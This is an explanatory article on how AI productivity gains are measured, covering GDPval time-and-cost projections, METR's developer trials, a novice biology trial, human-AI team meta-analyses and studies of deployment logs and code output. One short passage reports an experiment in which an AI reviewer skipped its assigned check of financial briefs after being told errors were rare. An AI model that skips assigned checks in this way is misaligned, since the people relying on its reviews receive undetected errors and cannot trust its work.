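where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the win rate and *H* the expert's time without AI. On average, the experts needed 404 minutes for a task and 109 to review a deliverable, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%,

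T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes, which makes the work 1.12 times as fast. The raw ratio of human time to model time is 90, but it leaves out the review and the failures.

Trying the model saves time only if *T* is less than *H*. Rearranging the formula gives a break-even win rate:

w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

The model's speed hardly affects this threshold, because reviewing takes 24 times as long as generating the work. Patwardhan and colleagues' results for four models show how misleading the raw ratio can be:

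| Model | Win rate | Raw speed ratio | One try, then redo | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o has the best raw ratio and is the only model of the four that would slow the expert down.

In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. This takes 1/w attempts on average, or 2.56 for GPT-5, so the expected time is 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is where the 1.39 comes from. The break-even win rate is still 28%, and below it each extra attempt wastes more time on average.

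### Testing the assumptions

The estimate for unlimited tries assumes that every task has the same 39% chance of success on every attempt. Suppose half the tasks have a 68% chance and half have a 10% chance, which still averages 39%. The expert would then need 5.7 attempts on average, which would take about 650 minutes, far longer than doing the work by hand. A sensible person would give up earlier, but the example shows that 1.39 isn't a safe estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the estimate could be off in the other direction, because experts would improve their prompts after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Both effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them.

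A similar problem affects the estimate for one try, because GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and have a 50% win rate, while the other half take 708 minutes and have a 28% win rate. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but more of the failures are on the long tasks. The expected time therefore rises from 360 to 393 minutes, which saves only 11 minutes.

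Assuming that every loss means a full redo, by contrast, lowers the estimated speedup. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, keeps the paper's averages but varies the time spent repairing a failed draft from nothing to a full redo, which gives a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Even a perfect model couldn't exceed the upper figure (404 / 113.5) unless review became faster.

GPT-5's results were probably between these limits, because graders who reviewed its losses called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid just those and used everything else, a task would take about 185 minutes on average, which is 2.2 times as fast. The firm would also accept some work weaker than its expert's.

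The 109-minute review time may not match review in an ordinary office either. Graders took that long to judge a task for the first time, and they had to compare deliverables and explain their choice. If a real review took half as long, GPT-5's speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.32. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent checking the expert's work, which makes the model look slightly worse.

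The time an expert takes to do a task without AI is uncertain too. The time and cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, but a summary table for the same 220 tasks gives 9.49 hours. The later conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues gives both figures without reconciling them. Using 9.49 hours raises the speedup to 1.24 and lowers the break-even win rate to 20%. A few tasks of up to 100 hours raise the average. For a task of the median length, 5 hours, the same review time and win rate would save the expert only about 4 minutes, although a shorter task would probably need a shorter review.

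The same calculation gives a larger saving for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 did GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as the experts, so it would need up to 37 minutes for a 404-minute task. With its score of 70.9% and the old review time, the expected total is about 263 minutes, which is 1.5 times as fast as an expert working alone. Its win rate is nearly double GPT-5's, but its maximum possible speedup is lower, at about 2.8, because it takes longer to produce each deliverable. Many later models have only an Elo score, such as Claude Opus 5.5's 1866 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, and the formula can't use a score with no human reference point.

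These calculations are all projections from averages. *Joules-to-GDP* instead uses recorded times for experts who completed GDPval tasks with AI, including setup, waiting, review and correction. On some tasks, the expert with AI took longer than the expert without it. They were different people, so the difference on a single task may be due to the person rather than the AI.

### What an uncaught error costs

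The formula also assumes that the review catches every fault, but a review can miss many. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI model, not a person, checked 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the model knew the true error rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it usually skipped the check, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

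Patwardhan and colleagues don't estimate how much uncaught errors would reduce their savings. The calculation that follows is not theirs, though it uses their figures. An expert's work on a task costs $361 on average, a review costs $86 and GPT-5's own work costs about $0.76. The expected cost with one try is

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

so the firm saves $54 per task. If a share *e* of deliverables contain a catastrophic error that the review misses, and each one costs *K* dollars, the saving becomes

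54 − e × K

On the graders' ratings, about 1.8% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If the review missed all of them, they would cancel the saving if they cost about $3,000 each on average (54 / 0.018). The exact figure would be about 10% higher, because the firm wouldn't pay an expert to redo work that it wrongly thought was fine. If the review caught nine out of ten, the threshold would be about $30,000. These thresholds are too low if experts also make catastrophic errors, because only the model's additional errors reduce the saving.

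Lijo calls the general version of this threshold the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if the average error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Errors in internal slides might meet that condition when errors in tax returns don't, even if the model had the same win rate on both.

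A firm could save much more by skipping the review, but it would first need good evidence that errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, somebody has to check about 300 deliverables of that kind and find no errors.

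## Trials of people working with and without AI

To measure time savings directly, rather than project them from win rates, researchers have to observe people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't can mislead, because the keenest users may also be more skilled or have easier work. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by assigning access to AI at random, either by person or by task. With enough people or tasks, the two groups differ on average only in their access to AI, so the difference in their results is the uplift from AI.

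When the outcome is working time, the usual measure is

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A result of −20% means that people took 20% less time with access to AI, so they finished 25% more tasks per hour (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). The formula measures the effect of having access to AI, whether or not people use it. If someone is allowed AI but ignores it on a task where it looks useless, researchers still count that task on the AI side. Otherwise they would be comparing tasks that suit AI with a mixture of all tasks.

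A model's success rate when it works alone doesn't determine its uplift, partly because the time saved depends on the user. In one GDPval scenario, the user tries the model once and redoes the whole task if the output is wrong. If the model gets 70% of tasks right and prompting and checking take 40 minutes, a specialist who needs 60 minutes to do a task alone would average 58 minutes with AI (40 + 0.3 × 60), saving almost nothing. A newcomer who needs 180 minutes would average 94, saving nearly half. A model can also help with a task it can't finish, such as by explaining an error message.

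### Randomising tasks or people

Researchers can randomise people, so that each participant works either with or without AI for the whole trial. They can instead randomise tasks, so that each participant does some tasks with AI and some without. Differences between participants, such as in speed, then largely cancel out.

Randomising tasks instead of people makes a small trial much more precise. Suppose 16 developers do about 15 tasks each. Their average times differ by a standard deviation of 50%, and the times for one developer's tasks differ by a standard deviation of 80%. With these invented figures, randomising tasks gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the change in time. Randomising people, with eight in each group, gives a margin of about 53 points, and the researchers would need roughly 112 developers to reduce it to 20.

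Participants in a task-randomised trial have to keep switching between working with and without AI, and what they learn with it on one task may help them on the next. Researchers also can't use this design to see what happens when somebody reorganises a whole week around AI. To study a skill that takes weeks to learn, they usually have to randomise people rather than tasks.

### METR's first trial: developers took longer

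Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described a real piece of work the project needed, such as fixing a fault, and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
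2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project's normal review.
4. The developer reported the time spent, including any changes after review.

The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so AI could not make them look more productive by splitting one change into three. Earlier field experiments that counted lines of code or completed changes were open to that problem.

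The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), after adjusting for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, that is like believing it took 80 minutes with AI when it took 119. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even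 though they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

The developers reported their own times, which is normally a serious weakness, but misreporting is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Developers who believed AI had saved them time would be more likely to understate their times with AI than to exaggerate them.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have.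 They warn that the evidence for any single cause is speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups.

Most of those causes would be weaker for a newcomer to a project, or for someone writing a small program from scratch. In an earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked every participant to build the same simple web server, and those with AI finished 56% faster. The task required no knowledge of an existing project, and it probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different.

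METR's trial also shows how much uplift can differ from what a model does alone. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change on their own, though they left out tests and documentation and broke style rules. Developers still took longer when they had access to a model of that ability.

### The follow-up: developers refused to work without AI

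In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
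| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance. If the two results are treated as independent, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly 2% of the time. The main concern is that only 10 of the 16 developers came back, at a third of the pay and with a different choice of tasks.

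METR calls the new data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. The lower pay probably put off others.

The developers who did join also chose their tasks more selectively. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

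Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. The true saving across all the tasks is 27%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 19%, and if the developer withholds all 40, it measures 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens only after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

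Problems also arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some did better or more thorough work in one condition than in the other. Others did something unrelated while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and needs 10 minutes of attention, the developer could reasonably report 10 minutes or 60.

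METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI would have saved more time on the missing tasks. METR knows only that developers expected it to, and in the first trial such expectations were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

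### Other ways to measure uplift

METR lists six other approaches. Each fixes a fault of the second trial but has a weakness of its own:

| Design | What it fixes | What goes wrong instead |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | People may accept a few days without AI when they would refuse months | A short trial costs more per hour and misses slow changes in how people work |
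| Randomising developers, not tasks | Nobody has to switch back and forth, and there is less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, since half would lose AI completely, and the result is less precise |
| Fixed tasks set by researchers | Developers can't choose what to submit | The tasks may be unlike real work and unusually easy for AI |
| Observing normal work | Nobody has to give up AI | There is no control group, and people use AI where they expect it to help |
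| Questionnaires | They are cheap and cover many kinds of work | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Testing agents alone | No human participants are needed | The result is the model's ability, not uplift |

The weaknesses of the shorter trials are an inference, while METR describes the others in its publications. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes running the fixed-task design regularly. Engineers would attempt about 50 fresh tasks every few months, at a cost of about $10,000 per new model. Fresh tasks would reduce contamination, but if they varied as much as those in the earlier example, 25 with AI and 25 without would give a margin of error of about 44 points, so the trial could detect only a very large effect.

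METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to read 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as soft upper limits because the records leave out work done without the agent. For example, someone who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall speedup of 2.5 times. The person with the highest estimate also ran the most agents in parallel, so a trial in which people do one task at a time may miss part of the benefit.

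The other approach was a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, which METR (2026) published in May. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

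Gains in speed and value can differ even when nobody misjudges either, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. In another note from May, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't affect documents, and the engineer still spends four hours on each, daily output rises from 4 documents and 4 code changes to 4 documents and 8 code changes.

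- The old workload of 4 documents and 4 changes would take 6 hours instead of 8, so output per hour on the old tasks rises by 33% (8 / 6).
- The new workload of 4 documents and 8 changes would have taken 12 hours without AI, so on the new tasks it rises by 50% (12 / 8).
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it goes from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap grows as AI gets faster at some tasks. When code changes take five hours without AI and one hour with it, METR's three figures are 67%, 200% and 124%. At the extreme, people use AI to build things they would never have spent the time to build themselves, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A trial's estimate therefore depends on whether participants chose their tasks with AI in mind. METR thinks its own participants' choices fell between the old mix of tasks and the new one.

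Counts of output can also overstate productivity gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers from an eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic that its researchers are probably more than twice as productive. He accepts that the gain could be less than twofold if the extra code is wordy or barely useful.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people who mostly could not recognise bad advice, unlike the expert developers in METR's trials. They were studying the biosecurity concern that AI might give beginners laboratory skills that could be misused.

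The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks. They received safety training but no technical guidance. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

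The trial found no statistically significant difference, but so few people succeeded in either group that this is not evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. These results suggest that beginners using these models in this way get a modest benefit, and that a very large one is unlikely.

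The results are much weaker evidence about other users and later models. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Someone with more practice might have got better help. Experts might also gain more, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial ended in August 2025, so it can't show how much models released in 2026 would help the same beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so succeeding in it wouldn't have shown that a participant could complete the whole project.

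The developers in METR's first trial hardly changed their opinion of AI with experience, but participants in the laboratory trial did. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This may be partly because a failed experiment is hard to overlook.

### When a person plus AI does worse than AI alone

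A trial that compares people working with and without AI can show that AI helps people, but it needs a third group, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people help the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Most used older kinds of AI that make predictions or classify images. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both when the person was stronger than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was stronger.

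Two tasks from one of these experiments show how this can happen:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the reviews, people would have scored 73% by always accepting the AI's answer. They scored 69%, which is what they would have scored by overruling it on a random 22% of the reviews and being right on 55% of those (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55). The results are therefore not evidence that they knew when to overrule it.

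Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's would have given an accuracy between 73% and 81% on the birds, so to reach 90%, people must have been fairly good at telling when the AI was wrong. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. People working with the AI came close to that limit on birds but were far below it on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

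People working with AI can trust it too little or too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which people ignored correct advice. It also cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Improving a model's accuracy can therefore make the resulting work worse if users stop checking its output.

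Generative AI does not seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 more recent papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so an average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

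AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for that analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because choosing the better of two measured results after the fact tends to favor a lucky one. The experiments varied greatly, and an average across essays, diagnoses and programming can't predict the result for one firm. The losses concern only the outcomes researchers measured, and an employer might accept slightly lower accuracy to have a person accountable for the decision.

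Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of a task than when both did the whole task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It fits the hotel review example, where people did the same job as the AI and then had to choose between the two answers.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that testing AI against people steers developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should put more effort into testing people and AI together. Besides the quality and speed of the work, they would measure whether people learn from the AI, how heavy their mental workload is, whether they trust the AI to the right degree, and how well people and AI recover from misunderstandings.

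The meta-analyses support part of this argument, since a model's score isn't enough to tell how well people will do with it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that different tests would change what companies build, but they don't test this claim. They propose keeping tests of AI alone for quick screening, using simulated users for early work on collaboration, and using real participants for systems close to release.

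The obvious objection is cost. They reply that researchers could share test platforms and reserve the expensive trials for important decisions, and they admit that simulated users probably don't get tired or make biased judgements as real people do. Recruitment may also be difficult, since METR's second trial suggests that money may not be enough to persuade people to work without AI. Comparing people who have AI with AI alone avoids this problem because no participant has to give it up, but it measures what people add to the AI, so it can't show how much the AI helps them.

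## Records from deployed systems

A company that already uses AI can study it without recruiting participants or asking anyone to work without it. Its logs record the requests people made, what the system produced and often what happened next. They cover real work, usually far more than a trial could. However, employees and customers chose which work to give the system, and their reasons for choosing it often affect the result.

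### Reading a success rate

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent resolves 80% of customer requests. With these invented figures, the same month of records could support four different rates:

| Question | What happened | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | The agent closed 480 of the 600 requests it received | 480 / 600 | 80% |
| Did the solution last? | 90 of those customers came back with the same problem | 390 / 600 | 65% |
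| How much did people correct? | Staff rewrote the agent's answer in another 60 cases | 330 / 600 | 55% |
| Out of how many requests? | Staff handled 400 more without trying the agent | 330 / 1,000 | 33% |

The 33% rate is the best guide to how much of the support work the agent does alone. But closing requests is a way for the company to keep customers, and the table doesn't show how many stayed.

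Some published figures count requests without measuring results. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users asked its coding agent Codex at least once for a task that would take a person over an hour. If only 1 request in 100 was that long and each user made 120 requests, about 70% of users would have made at least one (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) adds that a model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries. The figure is fair evidence that people try Codex on long tasks, but not that it finishes them.

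### How the choice of tasks changes the result

People tend to delegate the tasks they expect AI to do well. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and an office has 50 of each. Its staff delegate 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones:

| | Tasks | Delegated | Successes in the log | Successes if staff delegated everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 36 | 45 |
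| Hard | 50 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 37 | 55 |

The log shows a success rate of 82% (37 / 45), while the rate over all the office's tasks is 55%. In general, if kind *k* makes up a share wₖ of the work, people delegate a share dₖ of it and the agent succeeds on a share pₖ, then

logged success rate = Σ wₖdₖpₖ / Σ wₖdₖ

The shares of tasks that staff delegate can change faster than the agent's abilities. If the staff stopped delegating hard tasks, the logged success rate would rise to 90% even if the agent had not improved. If a new model instead doubled the success rate on hard tasks to 40%, and the staff responded by delegating 80% of them, the log would show 52 successes in 80 attempts, or 65%. The agent's success rate over all tasks would have risen from 55% to 65%, but its logged rate would have fallen by 17 points.

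The office could correct for this by having someone label every task as easy or hard before anyone decides whether to delegate it. Weighting the success rates on easy and hard tasks by each group's share of all the work would recover the 55%. The estimate would be imprecise because it would rest on only five hard tasks, and it would be too high if the staff had picked the easiest of the hard tasks to delegate.

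A better check is to give the agent a random sample of the tasks that people kept for themselves. In the original example, it would succeed on 33% of them (18 of 55), so the 82% figure is a poor reason to automate the rest of the work.

### Staggered introductions

Even an accurate success rate can't show whether AI made anyone more productive. That requires an estimate of what the same people would have done without AI. Companies often create the data for this estimate by accident when they introduce a tool to different teams at different times.

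Suppose team A gets an AI assistant in March and team B gets it in June. Before March, team A solves 2.0 customer problems per hour and team B solves 2.4. In April and May, both solve 2.6. A comparison of the teams in April would suggest that the assistant does nothing, while a comparison of team A with its own past would credit the assistant with the whole increase of 0.6. But team B improved by 0.2 without it, perhaps because the problems were easier that spring. Subtracting one change from the other gives

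effect = (2.6 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.4) = 0.4

Team A would have reached 2.2 without the assistant, so this is a gain of about 18%. Economists call the method *difference-in-differences*. When team B gets the assistant in June, a team still waiting for it can serve as the comparison. Several estimates from different months make it less likely that one unusual season explains the result.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used a staggered introduction of this kind in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support workers. The AI assistant they studied was an early one, so the study is now more useful for its design than as a guide to current models. The assistant mainly helped less experienced workers, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

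The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by the same amount before the tool was introduced, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. If managers gave the tool first to a team that was about to get better training, the estimate would include the effect of the training. The assumption is harder to defend when users decide for themselves when to adopt the tool than when a manager assigns it.

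If the benefit grows with practice, team A may still be improving in June because of the assistant. That makes it a bad comparison for team B, because team A's improvement would be subtracted from team B's gain. Newer statistical methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted.

### More code from the same developers

He and colleagues used a staggered design to study a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer publicly gave its engineers twelve months to double their merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. The company took no part in the analysis but shared its records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

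The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. In their main estimate, AI use at the level reached by April 2026 multiplied output by 1.46. This would raise a developer's output from about 21 pull requests a month to 31, compared with the observed average of 44.

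Output rose by about 12% as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. This later gain is less certain, because developers who submit more code also accumulate more AI-written code, whether or not AI is the reason they submit more. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and one of the stricter methods gives a result that is not statistically significant. These methods may also underestimate the effect, because AI use rose across the whole company in early 2026, so adjusting for each month's general trend removes some of the effect of AI.

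There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also produced more new features and bug fixes, not just routine updates. These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the target, but they don't measure the value of the extra code.

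The number of pull requests also leaves out spending and changes in code review. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request by the end. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

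Merged pull requests therefore received less human scrutiny at the end of the study than at the beginning. The share that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the reversal rate can't show whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years.

Reviews of AI-written code in public projects are also uneven. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A maintainer can spend an hour correcting code before it is merged, or nobody may read it at all, so a log of merges needs to be read with a record of the reviews.

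The company is a favourable case because it has many new projects and no limit on AI spending. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found among developers working on mature projects.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate step, because users benefit only when a developer releases the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI today may use it privately.

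The estimated effects shrink at nearly every step towards a finished product. The estimates combine the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
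| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Someone advertising an AI tool could truthfully cite the increase in commits, and a sceptic could cite the smaller increase in releases.

These estimates also depend on who adopts and when. A developer might start using an agent because they are about to begin a busy project, which would have raised their output anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Matching can't account for plans that developers had not yet acted on.

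Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weights, is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort and *Y* is the finished output, all starting at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

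The elasticity is calculated from the shrinking effects, so it describes the pattern but can't independently prove that people are the bottleneck. AI may also write longer code for the same function, which would inflate the first row of the table, and developers may put more into each release. Either would mean that the gap in useful output between the top and bottom rows is smaller than the table shows.

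The last thing to check is whether anyone uses the software. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen more slowly in Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four.

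The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. This part of the study tracks a trend over time without a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the results for individual developers. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which might be well worth building even for ten users. Still, the results show why an increase in code is not a reliable measure of an increase in useful software.

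### What the laboratories report about their own work

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic, for example, reports the share of its merged code that Claude wrote. Productivity may have grown much less than a high share suggests. If people kept writing as much code as before and AI wrote 90% of the new total, output would be ten times as high. In the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, but output per developer had only doubled. AI had replaced most of the code that people used to write themselves, as developers went from about 21 pull requests a month, nearly all without the label, to about 40 with it and 4 without.

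AI's share of merged code also depends on who gets credit when a person rewrites half of an AI's draft. Anthropic can work out this share from its private records. Outsiders can't, but they can look for traces of AI in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) did this for 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, and found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covers. This is a minimum because developers can use AI without leaving traces. Public code may also differ from the code a company runs to train its best models.

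Anthropic's other figure is broader. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI:

- At level 0, AI is not involved.
- At level 3, it collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction.
- At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
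- At level 5, it works with no person involved. Anthropic found no such work in any area it measured.

The scale describes how people and AI divide the work, and an agent could lead on an experiment that turns out to be useless. A rapid rise may also exaggerate the change in ability. If much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of it up to that level.

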